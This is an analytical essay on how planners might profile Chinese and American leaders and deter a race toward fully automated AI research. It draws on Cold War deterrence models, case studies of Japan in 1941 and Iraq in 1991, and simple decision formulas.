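A planner's profile is more useful if it divides AI supremacy into separate interests, because leaders can want it for several reasons: safety from a rival's domination, military advantage, economic growth, control at home, or prestige.

A leader who wants safety fears what a rival would do with a large lead, but doesn't need to be ahead as long as the rival isn't far ahead. Two leaders with this motive could both accept staying roughly level if each could check that the other was doing so. Two leaders who each want a military advantage over the other can't both be satisfied, because only one side can have it at a time.

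Economic growth doesn't require a lead in AI, since countries have often become rich by using technology that others invented. Control at home doesn't require one either, because censorship and surveillance software only has to be good enough for the job, even if other countries have better software. Prestige does require being first at something, but a government has some choice about what. After the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, the United States chose to race to the Moon.

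A leader's mix of motives determines what they would accept in place of supremacy. Someone who mainly wants growth might give up fully automated research in return for chips and access to foreign markets, and might also be deterred by sanctions that would cost more than the research could earn. Someone who mainly wants safety might settle for inspections. But no trade deal or security guarantee would satisfy a leader who wants supremacy for its own sake, perhaps because they believe their nation ought to lead the world.

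In an intermediate case, which may be the most common, a leader wants supremacy only as a means to another end, such as keeping the country safe, but believes that nothing else will achieve it. A leader who thinks the winner of the AI race will dominate everyone won't see extra missiles or trade agreements as a substitute for winning. From outside, this leader looks much like one who wants supremacy for its own sake. But this leader's position rests on a belief about what AI can do, and evidence might change it.

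DAPSE is not well suited to telling these leaders apart at first. It starts by giving every interest equal weight, because planners seldom have reliable information about which ones matter most. Two leaders who both want growth and supremacy would therefore begin with the same profile, even if one cared almost entirely about growth and the other hardly at all.

### What Beijing wants from AI

In a 2017 plan, Chinese leaders set the goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). But a country can lead in innovation without racing to superintelligence, and specialists disagree about whether China is racing to build it.

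On one reading, Beijing cares more about getting AI into wide use than about having the most powerful AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for "AI Plus", a policy of bringing AI into manufacturing, science, public services and most other parts of the economy. Its targets are penetration rates for smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. President Xi Jinping had also stressed practical applications, along with self-reliance in chips and software, at an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body.

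In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributes this to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Chinese developers talk less than American developers do about AGI as a turning point in history, although Chan names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu.

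Some prominent Chinese figures have argued openly for putting practical uses of AI ahead of AGI. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, collects their views in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more for China than pursuing AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China uses AI to solve practical development problems while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Qian suspects that even the state's enthusiasm for advanced robots comes more from a low birth rate and shrinking workforce than from a wish to build humanlike minds.

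Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes the opposing case that Beijing's strategy combines AGI with wide use, so it doesn't have to choose between them. The state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies like Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. The article cites Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty and artificial superintelligence is the ultimate goal.

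Stronger evidence for this reading came in March 2026, when the government told officials in its new five-year plan to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian explains that the Chinese term was ambiguous when Beijing used it in 2017 and could have meant general-purpose AI. The new plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so it now seems to mean AGI. In April 2025, the Politburo had also heard about AI from Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it.

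None of this shows that Xi has decided to race. Wu runs a company that sells AI, and his goals may differ from the state's. The Politburo heard a briefing, but that doesn't show what it concluded. The five-year plan only requires officials to explore AGI, and AGI doesn't appear in its executive summary. Xi has invoked the crash program that gave Mao's China nuclear weapons and a satellite, but as of 2025 there was no sign of a similar national effort to concentrate resources on AGI. Qian's judgment that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits this evidence best.

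A planner should still be careful about taking comfort from China's current priorities. Chinese companies are short of computing power, and Qian thinks the shortage helps explain why so many Chinese scientists favor a slower route to AGI through robots that learn from the physical world. If Beijing's priorities are a response to the shortage, they could change once it has enough chips. American Affairs, a policy journal, raises the possibility that China's emphasis on wide use is sincere, in which case it would probably last. Both explanations fit China's current behavior, so observing it won't settle which is right.

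Chinese labs could also cross a red line on automated research without anyone in Beijing having decided to seek AGI. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute had described a system that fed records of its own work back into training, and said it had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither organization called this work recursive self-improvement, the usual American term for AI that builds better AI. American analysts who searched Chinese documents for that phrase would have missed both announcements.

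Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person in July 2026. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took this as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called AI a new engine of growth and valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. He objected to "placing one country's security over that of others" and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He was obviously referring to the United States, and the complaint suggests that he worries about American domination, or at least about depending on American technology.

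Prestige was prominent in the speech too. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years and celebrated the founding in Shanghai of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which Beijing hopes to help write the rules for AI. Domestic law is better evidence of the concern with control at home. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The government's 2019 defense white paper predicted that intelligent warfare was coming, but public documents don't show how much weight Xi gives to military advantage.

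Xi was speaking to foreign guests, so the speech is better evidence of how he wants China to look than of what he would take risks for. Growth, control at home and much of the prestige he described do not require China to be the first to build a superintelligence. If he mainly wants these, he could tolerate giving up fully automated research. Fear of American domination is harder to address, because the losses he would accept would then depend on what he expects the Americans to do.

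Acting on a mistaken profile could also make it come true. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI policy, said in a December 2025 interview that he was thankful China did not seem convinced of AGI's importance, and that a country convinced late might take dangerous steps to catch up. If Washington threatened Xi in the mistaken belief that he was racing for superintelligence, it might persuade him that the race was worth joining.

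### How the United States looks from Beijing

A Chinese analyst writing the same profile of the American leadership would find much blunter statements. The White House called its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In it, the administration describes a contest for global dominance, compares it to the space race, and expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

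On September 13, 2026, a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He conceded that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In November he again said that the United States was ahead and the winner of the race would win everything, according to the Egyptian newspaper El Watan's *ترامب* (2026).

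Taken literally, these remarks describe a leader in the intermediate case, who thinks that nothing can replace winning. But two weeks after his trip to Ireland, at a summit in Washington, Trump agreed with Xi to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The agreement is consistent with Trump's remarks, because a president who believes that the winner takes everything can still want a way to deal with accidents. But it suggests that he has some latitude to cooperate with Beijing.

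Even the vocabulary is hard to interpret. The White House said that the two presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A year earlier, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) said that the Trump administration appeared more skeptical about AGI and superintelligence than the Biden administration, which had reportedly designed its chip export controls partly to secure a lead in AGI. Trump may have changed his mind, or he may just prefer the new term. An analyst in Beijing would have trouble telling which, as would many in Washington.

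Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. The Wire China reports that chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman predict AGI within a few years and warn of an existential threat to America's future if China gets there first. Their companies make the same argument when they ask the government for more energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation, and access to copyrighted material. A Chinese analyst could reasonably suspect that some of the talk about a race is lobbying, though the spending would be just as large either way.

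Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. State media don't necessarily repeat what Xi hears in private, but their reaction shows that an offer to talk can look like weakness.

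### Whom a threat would have to reach

DAPSE defines the decision unit as whoever can commit resources without being reversed. For much of American AI, that means a handful of companies and their investors. The president doesn't set their budgets. He could probably slow them with export controls, emergency powers or new legislation, though he would face lawsuits and opposition in Congress.

The events of September 2026 show how divided this group can be. The day before Trump's remarks in Ireland, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. None of the three could slow the whole industry alone, and Trump, who had more power to do it, did not want to. A profile would need to cover both Trump and the executives to capture the executives' willingness to slow down without overstating how likely a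 slowdown was.

China's planners would therefore have to consider several audiences. Investors care about returns, and some might decide not to invest if they saw a serious risk of losing a data center that cost billions. Executives also worry about falling behind one another, so each may refuse to stop unless the others do. The president cares about staying ahead of China. A Chinese threat that frightened investors could also give companies a new reason to ask for government help and the president a reason to provide it.

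Xi is closer to the single ruler planners might hope to find. The Party can order Chinese companies to stop what they are doing, and a chief executive who resisted would soon be removed. But Xi can only forbid what he knows about. Companies like MiniMax automate their programming to save money, without needing an order from Beijing. Qian found that state-backed labs also present their AGI research as part of AI Plus, to match official goals, so reports reaching the top may describe it as ordinary economic modernization. For a threat to work, the United States would have to tell Xi what his own labs were doing and convince him that it was dangerous enough to forbid.

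### Whether a lead would be decisive

According to Qian, the common view in Washington and San Francisco is a more elaborate version of Trump's claim that the winner of AI wins. On this view, the first country to automate AI research will pull ahead permanently, which is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja want a red line on automating it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on human and organizational change than on the technology's capability. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones.

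Suppose an American company builds a model that is a year ahead of any Chinese one. Before the US Army gains much from it, officers have to test it, change their procedures and retrain their units. Companies have to redesign their factories, and managers have to learn which decisions to trust it with. By the time they finish, China may have an equally good model. If most of the benefits of AI depend on slow changes like these, a research lead is useful but won't determine which country dominates the century.

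Some uses, however, need far fewer people. A small team with an extremely capable model might find weaknesses in a rival's military networks within weeks, without waiting for the rest of the army to adapt. AI research is another exception, because the companies that do it are among the quickest to adopt new tools. So the disagreement depends largely on whether large, slow institutions must adopt AI before it can give one country dominance. Economic growth requires this, and military advantage partly does, though it is hard to know in advance how much.

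For a profile, the leader's beliefs matter more than who is right, as Mueller observed about AGI generally. A leader persuaded by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would see less to gain from crossing a red line and less to fear from stopping short of it, and so should be easier to deter. Judging from his public remarks, Trump is not such a leader. Xi might be, since AI Plus is the sort of policy a government would choose if it expected widespread use of AI to decide the outcome.

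If wide use does decide the outcome, though, China can pursue supremacy by putting AI into its factories, hospitals and offices, and a red line at automated research would not stop it. To prevent this kind of lead, American planners would have to threaten China over ordinary economic activity, and hardly any government would accept that as a legitimate demand.

### How accurate leader profiles are

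There is little evidence on how accurate leader profiles are. Governments keep the profiles secret, and a leader's real reasoning may not come out for decades, if ever. DAPSE's designers tried their tool on several invented scenarios, mainly to find gaps in the method. Chesser includes one based on the real problem of foreign fighters entering Iraq. Analysts worked through it in four days, although the designers thought proper deterrence planning took months. Such trials can show that the steps fit together, but not that the resulting profile is correct. The designers listed language and history as obvious gaps in their questions.

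In September 1962, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba because it had never taken such a risk before. Soviet ships were already delivering them, and a spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14. CIA director John McCone later explained, in a now declassified document that Faris quotes, that the analysts had been "so convinced" that Soviet leaders would not accept a confrontation that they tended to dismiss contrary evidence.

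The analysts misjudged the Soviet leadership's appetite for risk, one of the main items in any profile. The Soviet Union was the adversary that Americans had studied most closely, and Leites had published his study of Soviet decision making eleven years earlier. McCone had suspected the truth in August, but he reasoned instead from the anti-aircraft missiles that the Soviets were installing on the island, which made most sense if there was something valuable to protect.

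One famous failure doesn't show how often profiles are wrong, since investigators rarely study crises that an accurate profile prevented. But the analysts' mistake could be repeated with AI. An American convinced that Beijing only wants growth could dismiss a report that a Chinese lab had automated most of its research, while one convinced that Beijing is racing for superintelligence could see every new data center as proof.

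DAPSE's designers borrowed a partial remedy for this problem from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. In his method, analysts set out several competing hypotheses and look for evidence against each one. The designers used it to test ideas for influencing an adversary, but it would work equally well for the two readings of Beijing's aims. If the Chinese state gathered the country's best chips into one project, or told its leading labs to stop releasing their models openly, that would be strong evidence against the view that it mainly wants AI to be widely used. Continued open releases would be only weak evidence against the view that it is racing, because a government could permit them while secretly working on something stronger.

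## Writing out the rival's calculation

To predict a particular choice, planners have to weigh the motives in a leader's profile against one another as the leader would. US Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006), the planning paper with the five-step method, contains a simple model for this. The model was written with invasions and chemical weapons in mind, but it fits any decision that a leader thinks over, including a decision to automate AI research.

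### Benefits, costs and the consequences of restraint

In the model, a leader considers the gains and losses an act would bring, and what would happen without it. Strategic Command calls the expected results of not acting the "consequences of restraint", which can be good or bad.

Every expected gain or loss has a value and a probability, as judged by the leader. A leader may value AI supremacy above everything else but think the country's labs have only a small chance of achieving it. The same leader may dread an attack on those labs but doubt that it will come. Planners can try to change either the value or the probability. Missile defenses, for instance, make an attack less likely to succeed without changing how much the attacker wants it to.

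The usual rule for deterrence is simpler. In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, Sagan (2000) wrote that a threat succeeds if the harm from punishment, multiplied by the chance that it will come, exceeds the expected gain. That rule leaves out what a leader expects to happen if they don't act. Strategic Command's drafters pointed out that deterrence can fail even when a leader expects to lose by acting, if they expect to lose more by holding back.

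Besides threatening denial or punishment, planners can therefore encourage restraint by convincing the leader that holding back will bring an acceptable, though not necessarily welcome, outcome. The drafters admitted that American aims sometimes make an acceptable outcome impossible, and that deterrence may then have little or no role.

Appetite for risk also matters, since two leaders who agree on every value and probability may choose differently if one is more willing to gamble. A cautious leader will often give up a plan over a small chance of disaster, while a risk-acceptant one plays down the possible losses when pursuing a large gain. During the Cold War, Americans assumed that keeping an opponent guessing about the US response would strengthen deterrence. Strategic Command warned that this works only on cautious opponents, because a gambler may see the uncertainty as an opportunity.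 Mueller's case for keeping a red line vague is thus stronger against a cautious rival than against a reckless one.

### Japan in 1941

Strategic Command uses Japan's decision to attack the United States as an example of a country finding restraint unbearable. Many senior Japanese officers knew that Japan would probably lose, since American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's.

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) explains how Japan's leaders came to prefer war. In July 1941 Japanese troops, who had been fighting in China for four years, occupied southern Indochina, which put Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies within their reach. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. He wanted to keep some oil flowing as a bargaining tool, and he had predicted that a complete cutoff would drive Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies.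 But hardliners in the State and Treasury departments refused every license and permit that Japanese importers needed. Roosevelt found out in August and let the result stand, so Japan lost 80 percent of its oil supply.

After that, Japanese leaders could estimate how fast waiting would weaken them. They had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if they fought a major campaign. Teiichi Suzuki, who directed the national planning board, warned in September that fuel stocks would run out by the following summer even under strict rationing. The Japanese navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage, and its planners correctly projected that American shipbuilding would cut this to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. These estimates gave Japanese leaders a reason to start the war soon if they thought it was coming anyway.

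Japan could have regained its oil supply by withdrawing from Indochina and China and leaving its alliance with Germany and Italy. Its leaders saw this as giving up Japan's standing as a great power, and they suspected that the Americans would use the oil to extract more concessions later. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and so should fight.

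Many American officials had considered mainly the damage a war would do to Japan. Dean Acheson, one of the State Department hardliners, thought no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. He was right about the disaster, but he had not considered how Japan's leaders viewed the prospect of staying at peace. The American ambassador in Tokyo had, and he warned Washington in early November that Japan might risk national suicide rather than yield to foreign pressure.

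The case is more complicated than Strategic Command's one-paragraph version. Japan's leaders did not think that defeat was certain. In a document prepared for a September conference, the military judged an American surrender close to impossible but said that American opinion might turn against the war after Japanese victories or a British collapse. Japan's leaders both overrated their chances and dreaded restraint, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. Much of what they could not bear to lose was land they had conquered, so the United States could hardly have made restraint comfortable for them without rewarding aggression.

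The timetable is most relevant to AI, because a government that expects its rival's lead to grow every month has the same reason to act early that the Japanese navy had.

### Iraq's chemical weapons in 1991

Strategic Command's fullest example is the American effort to keep Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons against the coalition that drove his army out of Kuwait. Saddam had reason to think chemical weapons would help him. They had kept Iran from winning its war with Iraq in the 1980s, and this time they might have slowed the coalition's advance, killed many of its soldiers and frightened some members into leaving.

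In Strategic Command's account, the United States tried to influence all three parts of Saddam's calculation. It deployed defenses against Iraq's Scud missiles, which made a chemical attack less likely to succeed. President George H. W. Bush warned of terrible retaliation. The coalition also made clear that it wanted only to liberate Kuwait, so Saddam could expect to survive if he held back. Strategic Command drew the calculation as a balance scale, with benefits on one side, costs on the other, and the consequences of restraint as the pivot. Making restraint more attractive moves the pivot, so the same costs weigh more.

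Bush gave his warning in a letter dated January 5, 1991, which the White House made public a week later (Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*). He wrote that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological weapons or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and that he would hold Saddam responsible for terrorism against the coalition. If Saddam ordered such acts, the American people "would demand the strongest possible response". Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused to deliver the letter. Secretary of State James Baker warned Aziz in person that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to remove the regime as well as free Kuwait. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that American forces might reply with nuclear weapons.

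The hint that the United States might use nuclear weapons against Iraq was a bluff. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, disclosed in their memoirs that nobody proposed using nuclear weapons at their Camp David meeting in December 1990, and that Bush ruled them out even in response to a chemical attack. The bluff could still have worked, because only Saddam's beliefs mattered. But Sagan points out that its exposure creates a problem for later presidents. Adversaries may dismiss another vague hint as a bluff, which will tempt presidents to make explicit nuclear threats that they then feel bound to carry out.

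The threat to the regime turned out to be weak too. Bush's secret *National Security Directive* of January 1991 made replacing Iraq's leaders "an explicit objective" if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed the oil fields. The National Security Archive notes that Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells and the United States still decided not to try to replace the regime. Sagan adds that Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets. Bush's letter had threatened the same response to all three acts, but Saddam refrained only from using weapons of mass destruction. Baker's spoken warning about chemical weapons may explain some of the difference, but Saddam probably had other reasons as well.

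Iraqi officials later said Saddam had feared nuclear retaliation. Sagan distrusts these statements, partly because Saddam could win sympathy abroad by posing as the victim of nuclear threats. Telling his commanders that he had spared Iraq a nuclear attack also sounded better than admitting he had feared for his own position.

Iraqi records captured after the 2003 invasion show that Saddam did fear a nuclear strike, but that this fear had little to do with chemical weapons. Iddon reports in *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* that, a month before invading Kuwait, Saddam told advisers the Americans or the British would use atomic weapons against him if the fighting went badly for them. David Palkki, who helped run the archive of these records, said in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) that Saddam thought a nuclear strike possible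 even if Iraq held back, and that he believed Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. A leader who expects to be punished either way has little reason to show restraint. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, used Iraqi records to study why Saddam did not use chemical weapons against Israel, and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence had played only a minimal role.

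The coalition's limited war aim may have mattered more than its threats. An article republished by MTV Lebanon (2013) describes Saddam's chemical weapons as a last trump card, saved to stop the coalition from marching on Baghdad. On this reading, he was better off keeping them as long as the coalition stayed away from the city. Events in 2003 fit this reading. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, Iraq was willing to concede most American demands but chose to fight once it was clear that only regime change would satisfy Washington. Still, these are guesses about the reasoning of one secretive dictator. Strategic Command's example shows how the parts of the model fit together, but it is weak evidence that American officials changed them.

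### A decision matrix for an AI race

Analysts have disagreed about whether to put numbers on such reasoning. In the Cold War they calculated how much damage each side's missiles would do. Strategic Command later turned to a method based on expert judgment. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Operations Research for Deterrence and Strategic Influence Analysis* (2010) used an invented crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary to test whether formal techniques could still help. It found promise in techniques that lay out a problem without relying on precise figures.

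DAPSE, the 2007 planning tool, takes a middle course. Each outcome in its matrix pairs a possible action by the adversary with a possible action by the United States. Users rank the outcomes separately for each of the adversary's interests, then add up the ranks. Chesser says the purpose is to find "influence levers", places where changing the adversary's expectations would make the unwanted act look worse than the alternative.

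The following matrix uses invented ranks to illustrate how a leader might decide whether to race toward fully automated AI research or pause. The leader cares about control at home, safety from foreign domination, and economic growth. The best outcome on each interest gets a 4 and the worst gets a 1.

| Outcome | Control at home | Safety from domination | Growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and suffer an attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
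| Race unhindered | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Both sides pause | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Pause alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the leader believes that the United States will attack if the leader keeps racing, and will itself keep racing if the leader pauses. Racing under attack then totals 5 and pausing alone totals 4, so the leader races and the threat fails, even though it is fully credible.

If the leader instead comes to believe that the United States would pause too, racing scores 5 and pausing scores 10, so pausing is clearly better. In this example, belief in a mutual pause therefore changes the leader's decision. But the leader must also keep believing the threat of attack, because racing unhindered scores 11, more than even a mutual pause.

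But the ranking depends on DAPSE's equal starting weights, and a planner who misjudged one weight could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If this leader cares twice as much about growth as about the other two interests, racing under attack and pausing alone tie at 6, and the threat might work without any promise.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the outcomes are. A leader would give pausing alone a 1 whether they thought it would be slightly worse than suffering an attack or would end the nation. This is a serious weakness in the AI case, where one stake may matter far more than all the others.

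### How likely failure has to look

A short formula can take the size of the stakes into account. It too is an illustration, and its numbers are on an arbitrary scale. Let W be the value that a leader places on winning AI supremacy, and C the loss if the other side stops the program and punishes the attempt. Let R be the value of restraint, which is negative if the leader expects holding back to end badly. Finally, let s be the chance, in the leader's own estimate, that the other side will stop the program. Racing then brings W with probability 1 − s and costs C with probability s, so the leader will hold back if

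(1 − s)W − sC < R

Solving for s gives the threshold that the leader's estimate has to exceed:

s > (W − R) / (W + C)

| Leader | W | C | R | Threshold for s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a modest prize | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Prizes supremacy | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Also dreads falling behind | 100 | 60 | −50 | 0.94 |
| Finds restraint as bad as failure | 100 | 60 | −60 | None below 1 |

A leader who sees a modest prize will hold back if the program has more than a one in four chance of being stopped. A leader who prizes supremacy will hold back only if failure seems more likely than success. If that leader also dreads falling behind, failure has to seem almost certain. Compared with holding back, racing leaves this leader 150 better off if it succeeds and 10 worse off if it fails, so the leader will race unless failure is at least 15 times as likely as success.

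When R falls to −60, failure is no worse than restraint, so the leader might as well try. No threat of this size will then work, however certain it is. Keith Payne would say that such a leader has no decision space, meaning that it sees no room to step back.

Sagan's version of the usual rule amounts to setting R at zero. A planner who used it on the leader who dreads falling behind would aim for a threshold of 0.625. If the planner convinced the leader that the program had a 70 percent chance of failing, the planner would expect deterrence to work, but the leader would still race.

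Many people who expect the winner of the AI race to win everything would belong in the third or fourth row, because that belief both raises W and lowers R. President Trump's public remarks, taken literally, would put him there.

Planners could lower the threshold from 0.94 to 0.68 by adding 60 to the punishment, or to 0.56 by making restraint 60 better, which raises R from −50 to 10. Improving restraint lowers the threshold further because the leader is certain to get the benefit by holding back, whereas the punishment comes only if the other side succeeds in stopping the program. The formula doesn't show which change would be easier to arrange.

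Raising s is also hard. To stop a secret program, a government has to detect it, decide to act, and succeed. If a leader puts the chance of each at 80 percent, the chance of all three is about 51 percent, which is too low to restrain any leader in the table except the one who sees a modest prize.

### Appetite for risk and fear of losing control

Suppose a risk-acceptant leader who prizes supremacy gives the cost of failure only half its weight. With R at zero, the threshold rises from 0.625 to 0.77. A cautious leader who counts that cost double would have a threshold of 0.45. Although the two leaders otherwise have the same profile, a 60 percent chance of failure would restrain only the cautious one.

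A leader's willingness to take risks may also depend on whether restraint looks like a loss. Strategic Command drew on the psychological account known as prospect theory, which holds that people gamble more readily to escape a loss than to make a gain. If it applies to heads of government, a leader who expects to lose by waiting will also tend to give less weight to the dangers of racing, and both the expected loss and the discounted danger will make deterrence harder.

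Fear of losing control of a superintelligence should make leaders more cautious. Suppose the leader who values supremacy at 100 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that success would lead to a disaster valued at −200. Winning is then worth 40 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200). With R at zero, the threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.40. A government could lower the threshold this much by persuading its rival that the technology is dangerous, without threatening anything more.

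The same fear has much less effect on a leader who dreads falling behind. With R at −50, the threshold falls only from 0.94 to 0.90. Even this may exaggerate the effect, because a runaway superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it. Suppose the leader expects the other side to build a superintelligence regardless, with the same 20 percent chance of disaster. Neither holding back nor failing would then avoid the danger, so it lowers the value of all three outcomes in the same way and the threshold stays at 0.94. Fear of losing control therefore restrains a leader who thinks holding back would prevent the disaster, but one who thinks it will happen anyway, or who trusts their own engineers more than the other side's, may even race faster.

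### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a race as one decision by one person. If a state instead advances in small steps, a tactic called salami slicing, the chance of punishment for each step might be too low to exceed any threshold.

The calculation also assumes that a program either succeeds or stops for good, but sabotage may only delay it. If a wrecked data center can reopen within a year, the loss from failure is smaller than C, the prize is still available, and the threshold rises.

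The figure for C also needs care because a leader whose program has failed is behind in the race, just like a leader who held back. With R at −50 and C at 60, being behind accounts for most of the loss from failure, and the punishment adds only 10. If a government could add a punishment of 60 on top of the 50, C would be 110 and the threshold would fall from 0.94 to 0.71. To restrain a leader who dreads falling behind, a threat has to make failure clearly worse than restraint. The RAND scholars' objection to MAIM rests on a similar point.

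The calculation also leaves out time. In 1941, Japan's leaders compared going to war then with fighting a worse war later. Similarly, a leader whose labs are losing ground might accept restraint today but not next year. The calculation leaves out retaliation as well. A leader might threaten war in response to sabotage, making the other side less willing to try it.

Most importantly, nobody can measure W or R, so a planner who used the formula to announce that a rival would back down at 68 percent would mislead everyone involved. It is still useful for checking whether a change makes the rival more or less likely to back down, and for noticing that a bigger threat does little when R is the main problem.

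### Whether the prize is too large for any threat

According to the "Jackpot Jinx" objection to MAIM, superintelligence is too great a prize for the threat of sabotage to deter rivals from pursuing it. The nuclear standoff is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Superintelligence, by contrast, might bring almost unlimited wealth and power, while sabotage is uncertain and may only slow a project down. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, so restraint could not be stable.

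If the prize is infinite, the objection holds, because any chance of winning, however small, would outweigh any finite punishment. But nobody governs a country as if a prize were infinite, and assuming so makes the calculation useless for every other purpose. One chance in a million would be worth as much as an even chance, and a leader would have no reason to prefer racing now to pausing for ten years and trying then.

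A very large but finite prize is a more serious problem. With C at 60 and R at zero, a W of 1,000 gives a threshold of 0.94, and a W of 10,000 gives 0.994, so sabotage would have to be nearly certain to work. Both thresholds depend on the leader getting none of the prize by holding back. If a mutual pause would lead to slower, shared development that the leader values at half of the 1,000, R is 500 and the threshold falls to 0.47. The size of the prize therefore matters less than how much of it a leader can get only by racing. A slower approach could still bring new medicines and faster growth to both countries, but it could not give both of them dominance.

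The objection also leaves out how each side's choice affects the other's. Suppose two leaders both set W at 100 and C at 60. Each values a mutual pause at 10 and pausing alone at −50, and each thinks the other has a 75 percent chance of stopping its program. For simplicity, racing is worth the same to each whether or not the other races. The threshold for a leader who expects the other to pause is 0.56, so if both are pausing, 75 percent is enough to keep them there. The threshold rises to 0.94 for a leader who expects the other to race, so if both are already racing, 75 percent is too low for either to pause alone.

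Both the pause and the race are therefore stable. The Jackpot Jinx is right that a race can sustain itself even under a serious threat of sabotage, but wrong that stable restraint is impossible, at least for prizes of this size. To end the race by threats alone, each government would have to convince its rival that the rival's program was more than 94 percent likely to fail. Between 56 and 94 percent, the outcome depends on whether each leader expects the other to pause.

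## Choosing what to threaten

A government that wants to keep a rival's leader from seeking AI supremacy can threaten to punish the attempt by damaging something else the leader cares about, such as the country's trade or the leader's hold on power. Threatening punishment fails if the leader thinks winning is worth the punishment. The government can also threaten to deny the leader supremacy by wrecking the AI program or making sure any lead is short, but this fails if the leader thinks the program will survive.

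MAIM relies mostly on denial, since its proponents want states to sabotage the AI program itself. But they sometimes write as if they meant punishment. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they urged the United States to make clear that any rival project aiming for superintelligence "will provoke retaliation". A foreign leader could take this to mean an attack on the project, on something else, or on both.

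### Finding something the leader values more

Planners look for a leader's most valued assets because the same damage hurts some leaders much more than others. A dictator who depends on a loyal security service may care more about its headquarters than about a port that matters far more to the country's economy. In its 2006 planning paper, US Strategic Command told planners to catalog the military, economic, political and social assets that adversary leaders value highly, and to maintain plans for striking them.

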